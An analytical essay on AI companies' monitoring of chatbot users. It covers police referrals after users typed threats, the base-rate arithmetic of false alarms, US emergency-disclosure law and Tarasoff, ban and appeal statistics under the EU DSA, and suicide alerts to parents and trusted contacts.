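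Police arrested Zhou that month. In June a prosecutor charged him with aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone, three felonies that together carried up to 25 years in prison. CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia*, a wire story based on court documents, describes the charges similarly. On 13 August Zhou pleaded guilty to all three in a deal that spared him prison. The court withheld adjudication, which in Florida lets a defendant serve a sentence without a formal conviction, and gave him eight years' probation. The sentence includes two years of electronic monitoring, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*.

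The case is good evidence that OpenAI's referral led police to the victim of a real crime. The screenshots are stronger evidence than the plea, because a defendant facing 25 years has a strong reason to accept probation whether or not he is guilty. The woman had saved the screenshots before the police came, and they did not depend on anything Zhou had typed to ChatGPT.

The case is weaker evidence that the referral prevented a murder. Zhou seems to have let his own deadline pass, and if his lawyer is right, he did not have the weapons he described. He might still have killed her by other means. The referral was correct if the aim is to find people who are threatening or stalking someone, but nobody can say whether it found someone who would have killed. A published precision figure would mean little unless the company explained which of these groups it was counting.

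### The Brazilian farmer and the woman in Florida

In the less settled Brazilian case, a 36-year-old farmer in the state of Espírito Santo allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted Brazil's Ministry of Justice, according to the news report that Rijo summarises. Police arrested the man on Friday 19 June, the day before he allegedly meant to act, as Bahia Notícias' *Pai é preso após usar ChatGPT para planejar assassinato do próprio filho* reported.

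No court has yet established what he intended, and his lawyer denies that he is guilty. He spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. The referral may have saved a child with a day to spare, or it may have put an innocent man in jail over what he had typed. BBC News Mundo's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026) uses the case to illustrate the wider problem of what to do about a possible threat before anyone has committed a crime.

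The farmer's lawyer also objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his client's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The deputy in Florida described Zhou's records as one-sided too. Replies can change what a message means. "I'll do it on Saturday, when he's asleep" reads like a confession, but it could be fiction if the chatbot had just asked how the next chapter begins. Replies might also show that ChatGPT encouraged the user, or that the user turned down help. Experts interviewed in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) stressed the need to examine the whole conversation. OpenAI's reviewers look at the exchanges around a flag, so police who receive only the user's messages have less context than the reviewers whose judgement they are supposed to check.

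Anthropic reported the Florida woman after she told Claude that she would shoot up a sheriff's office, and she was also arrested. She said she used Claude as a diary. People write violent thoughts in diaries without acting on them, but some attackers have also rehearsed their plans in diaries.

The Florida woman's arrest shows that officers took her words seriously, unsurprisingly, since they worked at the kind of office she had threatened. It is much weaker evidence that she meant them. Zhou's former girlfriend could describe his behaviour and produce his messages to her. The public accounts of the Florida woman's case have no comparable outside evidence because they rely on what she typed and how she explained it.

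Florida makes it a felony to send a written threat to kill in a way that another person may see. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the writer planned to carry out the threat, so even a conviction would not necessarily show that the danger was real. A defence lawyer could argue that someone who confides in a chatbot does not expect any person to read the conversation.

The absence of a shooting doesn't show whether the referral was right either. There would have been no attack if the woman was harmless, or if she was dangerous and the arrest stopped her. Because a false alarm and a successful prevention can look the same afterwards, some referrals will remain impossible to classify however carefully a company follows them up.

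### The arithmetic of rare threats

A handful of arrests cannot reveal how often referrals are wrong, but a short calculation shows why mistakes could easily outnumber correct reports. Let p be the base rate, which here is the share of users who are planning violence. Let s be the sensitivity, the share of those planners whom the software flags. Let f be the false positive rate, the share of harmless users whom it flags. Dangerous users with a flag then make up p·s of all users, and harmless users with a flag make up (1 − p)·f. The precision of the flags is:

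precision = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

Every number in this example is invented except the 900 million users. Suppose 90 of them are planning an attack in a given year, so p, the share of users who are planning one, is one in ten million. Suppose also that the software flags 90% of the planners and 0.01% of everyone else, which would be impressive for a program that has to tell threats from jokes and fiction. It flags 81 planners and about 90,000 harmless people. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are planners, is about 0.09%, or roughly one in 1,100.

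The software almost never flags any given harmless user, but it still produces many false alarms because there are ten million harmless users for every one planning an attack.

Suppose that human reviewers read all the flags, recognise 80% of the planners, and wrongly pass 1% of the harmless cases to the police. They refer about 65 planners and 900 harmless people. Precision rises to nearly 7%, about 75 times what the software achieved alone, but 14 of every 15 people reported to the police are harmless. Another 25 planners are not referred, because the software missed nine and the reviewers dismissed 16. At ten minutes a flag, reviewing the flags takes about 15,000 hours, which is a year's full-time work for eight or nine people.

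The results depend heavily on some of these numbers and hardly at all on others. Each row below changes the original example in one respect:

| Change | Harmless people flagged | Planners referred | Harmless people referred | Precision after review | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90,000 | 65 | 900 | 7% | 15,000 |
| Software flags all 90 planners | 90,000 | 72 | 900 | 7% | 15,000 |
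| Software wrongly flags 0.001% | 9,000 | 65 | 90 | 42% | 1,500 |
| Reviewers wrongly pass 0.1% | 90,000 | 65 | 90 | 42% | 15,000 |
| 900 users are planning attacks | 90,000 | 648 | 900 | 42% | 15,000 |
| Lower cut-off: software flags 99% of planners and 0.1% of others | 900,000 | 71 | 9,000 | 0.8% | 150,000 |

Software that never missed a planner would barely change the precision. Cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise it sixfold, whether the software or the reviewers improved. Better software would also mean that reviewers read the chats of 81,000 fewer harmless people.

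The base rate matters just as much, and it depends partly on what counts as "planning an attack". If that includes people like Zhou, who were harassing a victim and may or may not have gone further, there are more cases to find and more of the referrals are correct. A company could therefore improve its published precision by counting more kinds of behaviour as dangerous, without making better decisions.

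The number of referrals does not show what share of them are correct. The original example yields 965 referrals a year, or about 240 a quarter, which happens to be close to OpenAI's figure, but OpenAI's precision need not be 7%. If 900 users were planning attacks and the reviewers wrongly referred only 0.35% of the harmless flags, they would make 648 correct referrals and 315 mistaken ones. The total would be almost the same, but the precision would be 67%.

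### Why a second reader may make the same mistake

The example assumes that reviewers judge harmless chats that were flagged as accurately as other harmless chats, which is probably too generous. The 90,000 people flagged are the 1 in 10,000 harmless users whose writing looks most like an attacker's. Whatever caused the software to flag them is likely to mislead a human reviewer too.

Seeing the software's verdict can make this worse. A reviewer who opens a chat labeled "attack planning, 97%", for example, starts with an interpretation, and ambiguous lines then seem to confirm it. Psychologists call this excessive trust in a machine's output automation bias. Reviewers also risk blame if they dismiss a high score and the user later attacks someone, because they will have to explain that decision. If they pass the chat on, they can point to the score.

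If these pressures led reviewers to pass 5% of the harmless flags instead of 1%, they would refer 4,500 harmless people, and precision would fall from about 7% to 1.4% even though the software was no worse. A company that tested its reviewers on unlabelled chats but then had them review labelled ones might not notice the drop.

The same mechanism can hide real threats. If the software labels a plan as fiction, a reviewer who sees that label may stop looking for signs that the plan is real. Hiding the label until reviewers have read the conversation and recorded a judgement would partly address this, though they would still know that the chat had been flagged.

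Evidence from outside the chat helps more. Suppose police looked into all 965 referrals, confirmed 90% of the real planners and wrongly confirmed 5% of the harmless people. They would have confirmed 58 planners and 45 harmless people, a precision of 56%. Officers made this kind of check when they visited Zhou's former girlfriend, from whom they could learn a great deal before confronting him. But police have to investigate a harmless person to find out that a referral was mistaken.

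### What US law allows

Federal law leaves most decisions about police referrals to the companies. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that carry or store the public's electronic communications from disclosing the contents. But under an exception in 18 U.S.C. 2702, a provider may give a government body communications relating to an emergency if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury to any person requires disclosure without delay.

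The section permits disclosure but does not require it, so a company that stays silent about a threat does not violate this law. A company that reports a harmless user in good faith has a defence if the user sues. The statute therefore does little to discourage either missed threats or false alarms.

OpenAI (2026) uses nearly the same test in its policy on government requests for data, but its standard for its own referrals is narrower and requires an imminent and credible risk. Congress also used a narrower test when it created the exception in 2001, requiring a reasonable belief in an "immediate" danger. A year later it dropped the word "immediate" and required only a good-faith belief. OpenAI could probably have reported the Tumbler Ridge account lawfully in June 2025 if its leaders had honestly believed that the danger called for prompt disclosure. The exception also covers danger to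 the user, so the company's earlier practice of not reporting people who threatened only themselves was its own choice.

The emergency exception allows disclosure only to federal, state or local government bodies in the United States, which may be why the report about the Brazilian farmer went through the FBI. It does not let a company show a threatening message to the person it threatens. Since the Act defines "contents" to include the meaning of a message, even a brief warning to Zhou's former girlfriend might have needed another legal basis, such as consent Zhou had given in the terms of service.

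The Act may not cover chatbots. Congress wrote it for email and rented computing, where a company handles messages between other people. Someone who writes to ChatGPT is arguably writing to OpenAI, and the recipient of a message is usually free to pass it on. If courts took that view, users would have to rely on other privacy laws and the company's promises.

The same section could also provide some of the missing data. It requires the attorney general to report to Congress each year the number of accounts from which the Justice Department received communications under the emergency exception, and to summarise the basis for the disclosures in cases the department closed without charges. The FBI is part of the department, so the reports should include referrals like Zhou's if OpenAI relied on this exception. Companies do not control this count, although it would leave out cases they sent straight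 to local police, and a closed investigation does not prove that the alarm was false.

### The comparison with therapists

Therapists in much of the United States have a stronger obligation. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. Officers detained him, decided he was rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later he killed her.

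Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim when a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else. The duty applies if the therapist recognises the danger or should recognise it by the standards of the profession. Depending on the case, the therapist might have to warn the victim, call the police or take some other step. California later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims, and other states have their own versions of the rule.

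The argument for giving AI companies a similar duty is that they, too, may be the only ones who know about a threat, and a victim who doesn't know about it can't protect herself. The therapists' side in *Tarasoff* objected that nobody can predict violence reliably. The court accepted that prediction was difficult, but it considered some unnecessary warnings acceptable because other warnings might save lives.

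But the therapist is in a much better position to judge than a reviewer. Poddar's psychologist had met him and could ask what he meant. A reviewer at OpenAI reads a stranger's words and, from what the company has described, does not question the user. One honest answer would clear up many of the cases that involve fiction.

The therapist also starts from a far higher base rate. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one in ten patients who name a person they want to kill intends to do it. A therapist who recognises 80% of those patients, and wrongly believes 10% of the others, would be right in 47% of warnings. This therapist misjudges harmless people ten times as often as the reviewers in the earlier example did, yet the reviewers' precision was only 7%. A duty that works reasonably well in a clinic could produce mostly false alarms when applied to everyone who uses a chatbot.

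*Tarasoff* also shows that calling the police may not be enough, since the police looked into the psychologist's referral and Tarasoff still died. A company that wanted to match the therapist's duty would have to ask what happened after its report, and perhaps report again if the threats continued.

### Missed attacks, needless visits and silence

Whether low precision is acceptable depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose that one in five correct referrals stops an attack that would have killed one person. The 65 correct referrals in the original example would then save 13 lives, and there would be about 70 mistaken referrals for each life saved. Most people would probably accept that if a mistaken referral meant a short conversation on the doorstep. They would be less willing if it meant armed officers at the home of someone in a mental health crisis, or weeks in custody.

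This favourable average does not mean that the company should report more people, because the next few thousand referrals may be harder to defend than the first few hundred. With the lower cut-off in the last row of the table, reviewers would refer about six more planners and 8,100 more harmless users. On the same assumptions, that would save 1.3 more lives, with more than 6,000 needless referrals for each life saved. Reviewers would also have to read the chats of another 810,000 harmless people.

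Monitoring may also make users confide less. If the lower cut-off became known and led a tenth of the planners to stop confiding in ChatGPT, the reviewers would refer 64 planners, one fewer than before the change. Many more people with no plans might also keep quiet about their anger for fear of a police visit, and some would lose a chance to calm down or hear about a helpline.

Some evidence of this comes from therapy. In *Doing Their Duty*, a 2014 study in the Journal of Law and Economics, the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that introduced duties to warn at different times. He estimated that mandatory duties raised homicides by about 5%. One possible explanation is that patients hid violent thoughts or avoided treatment. The estimate is uncertain because states differ in many other ways, and it does not directly show what any patient held back.

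Chatbot users may react less than patients do, because many of them never read the company's policies. But arrests such as Zhou's make more people aware of the monitoring. Some may then avoid typing threats they do not mean, but anyone with a real plan also learns to keep it out of the chat.

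## What ban and appeal figures reveal about mistakes

Companies ban far more users than they report to the police, and banned users can appeal, so bans ought to provide better evidence of mistakes than police referrals do. Anthropic reports that between January and June 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans.

### How many bans a person could have read

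Anthropic closed about 63,000 accounts a day over the six months. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 2,100 full-time reviewers. At that pace, a team of 100 would review 540,000 accounts, just under 5% of the total. At one minute per account, the company would need about 210 reviewers, and they would have no time to follow a pattern across several conversations.

Anthropic does not say how many of the bans a person decided. The overview of its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the company's detection and enforcement systems as powered by Claude models that act as classifiers, so software probably closed most of the accounts on its own. Reviewing the appeals by hand would have been more manageable, since about 75 people could have spent ten minutes on each, but Anthropic does not say that people read them.

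Many of the bans may not have required anyone to read a conversation. Anthropic also closes accounts that break its terms of service or its policy on supported regions, and it can correctly ban someone for using Claude from an unsupported country without reading any messages. The 11.4 million bans therefore don't all involve dangerous or abusive messages.

A year earlier, in the first half of 2025, Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts, about a sixteenth as many. At the time it cited only usage policy breaches as grounds for a ban, so part of the increase may come from counting more kinds of ban. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, warn that such simple counts mix several factors. A rise can mean more abuse, stricter enforcement or a change of policy.

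### Two percentages that are easy to misuse

The 42,000 reversals equal 10.6% of the 398,000 appeals and 0.37% of the 11.4 million bans. Neither percentage shows how often bans are mistaken, so a critic can't use the first to claim that Anthropic gets one ban in ten wrong, nor can the company use the second to claim that it is right more than 99% of the time.

Of the people who appealed, 10.6% succeeded, and roughly 0.37% of all banned users both appealed and won. Judging the bans would require the share that were mistaken, including those nobody contested. The false positive rate, used earlier for police referrals, is a share of all harmless users, and Anthropic does not give their number alongside its ban figures.

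The published totals are compatible with very different numbers of mistakes:

- If every wrongly banned user appealed and Anthropic recognised every mistake, it made 42,000 mistakes, or 0.37% of bans.
- If one in five wrongly banned users appealed and Anthropic recognised half of those mistakes, it made 420,000, or 3.7% of bans.
- If the people who appealed were typical of everyone banned and Anthropic judged every appeal correctly, it made 1.2 million, or 10.6% of bans.

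In the second case, if Claude had 100 million harmless users (an invented figure), the false positive rate would be 0.42%. The number of mistaken bans could also be lower than 42,000, because a company may restore an account as a second chance, and some of the reversals may concern bans from an earlier period.

Only about 3.5 appeals arrived for every 100 bans, and the people who appealed are probably not typical of those banned. Someone who has lost years of work has more reason to appeal than a spammer with a thousand accounts. But some wrongly banned users will not appeal either, because they missed the email, opened another account or did not want a stranger to reread an embarrassing chat. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) warns that misuse of the complaints process may itself lead to action, which could put off a few more.

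Anthropic's success rate for appeals was fairly steady until 2026, and then it tripled:

| Period | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals divided by appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The figures for the older periods come from earlier editions of the same Anthropic page and from the company's report on late 2025. The jump could mean that a new detection system banned many innocent people, that appeals staff became more generous, or that more people with good cases learned how to appeal. A breakdown by reason for the ban would help to separate these explanations, but Anthropic doesn't publish one. A company could also bring the figure to zero by rejecting every appeal.

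### When the company rejects a valid appeal

On 5 June 2026, OpenAI mistakenly suspended some users and restored their access within three hours, according to a copy of its status notice in Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). In *Account Deactivated*, on OpenAI's forum, the user rvarella complained that the company was still denying appeals without explanation. OpenAI confirmed in a reply that a known issue had deactivated some accounts by mistake.

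In another forum thread, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, OpenAI told a user that the frustration was understandable, "especially if your appeal was processed before the broader fix". The reply gives 5 July as the date of the mass suspension, which may be an error or may refer to a second incident. Either way, it suggests that OpenAI rejected some appeals before it fixed the underlying fault. Treating every rejected appeal as proof of a correct ban would wrongly count those users as rightly banned. Users whose accounts OpenAI restored in bulk might not appear in appeal statistics at all.

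Social media companies reverse their decisions much more often than Anthropic. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services. Maynard tallied very large platforms' reports for late 2025 and found reversals in 39.1% of decided complaints overall and 46.2% at TikTok. These figures do not show that Anthropic is more accurate, since most concern posts and other content rather than chatbot accounts, and Maynard calls the reversal rate a "self-graded" error rate.

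Outside review means platforms no longer grade their own decisions, but it still covers only the decisions that users dispute. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and social media platforms, had issued more than 1,500 decisions by August 2025. It overturned the platform in over three-quarters of them, according to its *Transparency Report* (2025). Some of those were default decisions, made because the platform had sent no content, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. The problem is worst for bans. An outside reviewer cannot tell whether a ban was right without seeing what the user wrote, and platforms were unable or unwilling to supply the content in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026).

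Appeal figures also don't capture false negatives, because people appeal only when a company has acted against them. The nearest equivalent is a user report that gets no response. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, sent OpenAI 20 reports through the company's EU form, and 19 went unanswered. The sample is small, and OpenAI may have read some reports without replying, but a company's appeal figures would never have shown the problem.

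### What OpenAI must publish in Europe

OpenAI's main transparency page gives no totals for bans, appeals or reversals. The company's yearly DSA report gives more information, but only about users in the EU.

Article 15 requires online services to publish figures on government orders, reports of illegal content, the moderation they carry out on their own initiative and the complaints they receive. Online platforms must also report the grounds for those complaints, the decisions, the median time taken and the number of reversals. For automated moderation, a clause reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* requires "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Article 24 adds the number and outcome of disputes before outside bodies such as Appeals Centre Europe, and the number of users suspended for repeatedly posting plainly illegal content or filing baseless complaints.

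OpenAI published its report for 2025 as a set of spreadsheets with a letter, the *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. In it, the company says it uses both automated tools and human intervention, with safeguards to limit "erroneous or disproportionate outcomes". The letter gives no error rate, number of moderators or total number of complaints, and refers readers to the spreadsheets for data.

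The letter explains how OpenAI counts, and the method makes it risky to divide reversals by suspensions. OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions of the service. If it warned 900 people and suspended 100, it would report 1,000 suspensions, and ten reversed suspensions would look like a reversal rate of 1% instead of 10%. It also counts each action separately, so one piece of content can produce several entries.

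In its report for 2024, OpenAI was more specific about the role of people. It said that the individual violations that could lead to a ban were "typically" the result of manual review, and that a human agent read the appeals. Software recorded each account's violations and sent warnings. By May 2026, OpenAI wrote more loosely on its general moderation page that staff "may review" flagged content and "may reassess" a decision on appeal. This wording commits OpenAI to less, though its practice may not have changed.

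The 2024 report's section on accuracy gave no error rate either. OpenAI wrote that its staff regularly checked reviewers' work, and that a new moderation model had improved by 42% on an internal test. The test measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how precise a classifier remains as it catches more violations. A perfect score is 1. A 42% improvement could mean a rise from 0.2 to 0.28 or from 0.6 to 0.85, and readers cannot work out the number of wrongful bans from either.

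The rules have since become stricter. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced standard templates with a section for indicators of accuracy, and companies had to use them for data from July 2025. But the legal requirement concerns the error rate of "automated means", so a company can complete the section without measuring how often its human reviewers wrongly ban a user or dismiss a threat.

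On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine and gave OpenAI four months to comply with additional duties (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). ChatGPT's search feature had about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, roughly four times the legal threshold. The duties apply from January 2027 and include reports every six months and yearly independent audits (Tech Policy Press, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

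The label "search engine" matters for human review because, in its templates, the Commission asks only very large online *platforms* about moderators' qualifications, training and support. OpenAI may therefore still not have to answer those questions. It is also unclear how much of the moderation of ordinary chats, as opposed to searches, the new reports will cover.

### Why "accuracy" can mislead

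Even if OpenAI published an accuracy of 95%, readers might learn little from it. Wei and colleagues built a crude filter that removed any comment containing one of ten keywords, and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which about 100,000 were toxic. The filter removed 57,000 comments, and 58% of those were toxic. It found only 33% of the toxic comments, but its accuracy was nearly 95% because most comments were harmless and it left nearly all of those alone. A filter that removed nothing would have been about 94% accurate.

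Wei and colleagues argue that regulators should ask for precision and sensitivity (which they call recall). Low precision harms free expression because each false positive silences someone who broke no rule, while low sensitivity leaves victims less protected. A single accuracy score doesn't show whether a company bans too many people or too few.

### A random audit

To measure mistaken bans, a company could draw a random sample of all its bans, whether or not they were appealed, and have independent reviewers reread the conversations. Suppose they reread 1,000 of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans and judged 50 to be mistaken. The estimate would be 5%, or 570,000 accounts, with a sampling error range of about 3.7% to 6.4%. If two reviewers each spent ten minutes on every account, the work would take about 330 hours. That is far less work than handling 398,000 appeals, and the company would learn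 far more about how many of its bans were mistaken.

The reviewers should not work for the company or see its original decision, and two of them should read each case separately. The audit should report how often they agree, because a "mistake" that only one of two careful readers recognises may be a hard case. When violations are rare, overall agreement can be high even if the reviewers are unreliable. Two people who each marked a random 2% of chats would agree on 96% of all chats, but of the chats that at least one of them marked, only about 1% would be marked by both.

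Finding what the software missed also requires sampling unflagged conversations. Most would be harmless, so Wei and colleagues recommend stratified sampling, grouping conversations by a classifier's score and sampling each group separately. In their simulations, the best version cut human labelling by up to half. Facebook already estimates how common rule-breaking is by sampling posts that people see, though posts are usually less private than chats.

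Suppose a company has a million unflagged conversations, of which 10,000 scored just below the cut-off. Reviewers read 1,000 of those and find 100 violations, which implies 1,000 in the whole group. They read 4,000 of the other 990,000 and find two, which implies about 500. The software therefore missed around 1,500 violations. If it correctly flagged 3,000, its sensitivity was about two-thirds. This estimate is shaky because 500 of the missed violations are extrapolated from two conversations, so the company should report a wide range.

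This method works much better for common violations, such as harassment or fraud, than for planned attacks. In the earlier example of police referrals, the software missed nine planners among 900 million users. A random sample of 100,000 unflagged users would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including any of the nine.

OpenAI wrote in its 2024 report that human raters periodically check its classifiers' output, so the company already does part of this work. It could publish the results and let outsiders repeat the check. The DSA's independent auditors could do this, although the Act does not require them to reread a random sample of chats.

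In such an audit, rereading bans mostly exposes people the company has already accused of something, and it may help users who were banned by mistake. Rereading unflagged chats is more intrusive because it exposes thousands of people who have given no cause for suspicion, perhaps while they were asking about an illness or a divorce. Removing names helps only partly, since people often identify themselves in what they write. Asking for consent would be more respectful, but people with something to hide would tend to refuse, so the audit would underestimate how much the software misses.

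## Suicide-risk alerts to parents and trusted contacts

When someone writes to ChatGPT about suicide, the person in danger is usually the user, and closing the account would not protect them. OpenAI can instead alert someone close to the user. Since September 2025, it has alerted parents who have linked their accounts to a teenager's. Since May 2026, adults have been able to use a feature called Trusted Contact to name a friend or relative to be alerted. In both systems, software flags conversations and a person reviews them before OpenAI sends an alert.

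### When a teenager writes about suicide

Suppose Maya, who is sixteen, accepts her mother's invitation to link their ChatGPT accounts. According to OpenAI's help page *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, a teenager can link to only one parent at a time. Either of them can end the link, but Maya's mother would be notified if Maya did. Alerts are on by default, and her mother cannot read her chats.

If a teenager named Maya tells ChatGPT that she has decided to end her life, software detects the message and passes it to what OpenAI calls a small team of specially trained people. If they see signs of acute distress, her mother gets an email, a text message or an alert on her phone. A representative quoted in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) said the company has committed to sending the alert in less than an hour.

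Maya's mother receives a notice that Maya's activity may indicate a serious self-harm concern. It links to helplines and other support but leaves out the conversation. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI conceded that some alarms would be false but argued that alerting a parent was better than staying silent. The company added notices about eating disorders in August 2026 (*ChatGPT for Teens*).

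### When an adult does

Once OpenAI identifies Maya as 18 or older, the alerts to her mother stop. To replace them, she would have to set up Trusted Contact, which OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes step by step.

Suppose Maya, a ChatGPT user, names one adult, her brother, as her trusted contact. He has a week to accept. If software later detects that she may be talking about harming herself in a way that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT warns her that it may notify him and suggests ways to start the conversation with him herself. Trained reviewers then assess the case, which OpenAI aims to finish in under an hour. If they also think she may be in serious danger, her brother gets a short message.

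The sample alert in OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* tells the recipient that the user "discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern". The alert includes no quotations from the chat, no time and no indication of how urgent the case is.

According to the same help page, a conversation will not go to human review unless the user gets a warning. That promise presumably covers only this feature, since OpenAI could still review a chat for threats to other people. Even so, it is more openness than users get in other safety reviews. The parental controls page mentions no such warning for teenagers.

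The warning could also prompt Maya to try to stop the alert. She can remove her brother in her settings at any time, but it is unclear whether removing him during the review would stop the message.

OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises recipients to ask plainly about suicidal thoughts and to call emergency services if they fear immediate danger. Maya's brother may therefore have to decide whether to call an ambulance even though he knows less about what she wrote than the reviewer who alerted him.

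### Why these cases do not go to the police

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was "currently" not reporting users to the police if they threatened only themselves, citing the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT. Many people would presumably stop confiding in it if they expected police to come to their home. Armed police can also frighten someone in a crisis and make the situation more dangerous, though OpenAI did not make this argument.

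The word "currently" allowed for a change, and five weeks later the company was considering one for teenagers. When it announced parental controls, it said it was working out when to contact the police or other emergency services, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent.

In April 2026, OpenAI published a commitment to notify the police, but it covered only risks to others. For users at risk of harming themselves, the company described offering helplines, encouraging them to talk to loved ones and, in the most serious cases, advising them to seek emergency help. Its later pages on Trusted Contact and parental controls do not list calling the police as a step either.

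The exception appears to still apply to adults, although OpenAI has not repeated it in these later descriptions. The company has not explained whether it adopted the emergency procedure it was considering for teenagers. The published process does not show what the reviewers would do next if Maya's mother slept through the alert.

### How many conversations there are

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It warned that such figures may change materially as its methods improve. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users when the estimate was published in October 2025, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025), so the estimate implied at least 1.2 million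 people a week.

OpenAI has since claimed more than a billion weekly users, according to Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*. If the share has not changed, that makes 1.5 million people a week, or about 8,900 an hour. Spending ten minutes on one conversation from each of them would take 250,000 hours a week. If each reviewer read for 35 hours a week, OpenAI would need about 7,100 reviewers.

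The actual queue must be much smaller, because the company can alert someone only if the user has a linked parent or a trusted contact. OpenAI has not published how many do. The table shows how much depends on that number, assuming that every such user with signs of suicidal planning produces one case a week:

| Share of the 1.5 million with someone to alert | Cases a week | Hours of reading | Reviewers needed |
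|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,500,000 | 250,000 | 7,100 |
| 10% | 150,000 | 25,000 | 710 |
| 1% | 15,000 | 2,500 | 71 |
| 0.1% | 1,500 | 250 | 7 |

A team of 50 could read 10,500 cases a week, or 0.7% of the total. OpenAI calls its team small, so either few users have signed up, the software passes on only the most alarming cases, or both.

False alarms are less of a problem here than with planned attacks, because suicidal conversations are far more common. In the earlier example, only about one flag in 1,100 was correct. With the same error rates and a base rate of 0.15%, about 93% of flags would be correct.

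That figure measures only whether the software finds people who write about suicidal plans. Most people who think about suicide do not attempt it, so precision would be much lower if "correct" meant that the user would otherwise have attempted suicide. Reviewers have to make this harder judgement from the text alone, and even clinicians often disagree about such conversations.

### How a backlog grows

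Suppose *a* cases arrive each hour and the team can read *c*. When *a* is larger than *c*, the backlog grows by *a* − *c* cases an hour. A new case that joins a queue of *B* waits about *B*/*c* hours.

If 15,000 cases arrived each week and 50 reviewers could read 10,500, the backlog would grow by 4,500 a week. After four weeks it would reach 18,000, and a new case would wait 12 days. Even a team that is somewhat too small falls further behind every week until the company hires more people or sends them fewer cases.

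Even a team with enough capacity on average can miss a one-hour target. Suppose reviewers can read 60 cases an hour around the clock, or 1,440 a day. If 90 cases arrive each hour from 10 p.m. to 2 a.m. and 40 arrive each hour for the rest of the day, the daily total is only 1,160. But by 2 a.m. 120 cases are waiting, and a new case waits two hours for a reviewer. Cases that arrive between midnight and 5 a.m., about a quarter of the day's total, wait more than an hour.

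Sorting by urgency helps the people at the top of the list and makes everyone else wait longer. If the software gives a suicidal user's message a low score, the alert may come too late to help. Raising the cut-off for review would shorten the queue, but reviewers would then never see those low-scoring messages. Reviewers could instead spend five minutes on each case, but they would make more mistakes and see more distressing material.

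### Do the alerts arrive?

OpenAI has not published how many alerts it has sent, how many were mistaken or what happened to the users afterwards. Its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, in October 2026, gave figures on usage and break reminders instead. Teenagers averaged less than 15 minutes a day on it, and nearly half of those who saw a break reminder paused or left within five minutes, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of Reuters' reporting.

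The best outside evidence comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American nonprofit Common Sense Media. Its testers posed as teenagers on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's account. They wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for between under five minutes and an hour, and no parent received an alert.

In longer tests, which ran for weeks, the Youth AI Safety Institute received four alerts. Two came from an account it used in July and August. One arrived three hours after the first crisis-level message, and the other arrived three days after it. The other two alerts came from an account it used after OpenAI launched a mode for teenagers in August, and both arrived within an hour. Neither of these later alerts gave the time of the conversation, and no more followed, although the testers kept writing about the same subjects.

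OpenAI replied that most of the short tests had probably finished before the alerts became active. The company told reporters that linking accounts can take several hours because it checks the parent's identity to avoid connecting a teenager to a stranger. The Institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours and others for less. It stood by its results but did not say how many accounts were in each group. If only two or three had been linked for long enough, the lack of alerts is much weaker evidence than if a dozen had been.

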